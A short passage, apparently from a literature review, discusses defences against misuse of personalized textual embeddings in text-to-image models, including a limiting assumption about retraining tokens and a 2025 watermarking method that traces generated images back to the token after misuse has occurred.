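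They also assume that a misuser can't train a new token for the same subject. This assumption doesn't suit the Eiffel Tower, since anyone can find photographs of it. It is more reasonable for a private person or an unpublished design, because the token may be all a stranger can get.

Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Misuse of Personalized Textual Embeddings for Text-to-Image Models*, watermark a token without restricting its use. A decoder can then recover the watermark from pictures generated with the token. The watermark can provide evidence after misuse has come to light, but it doesn't stop anyone from making the pictures.
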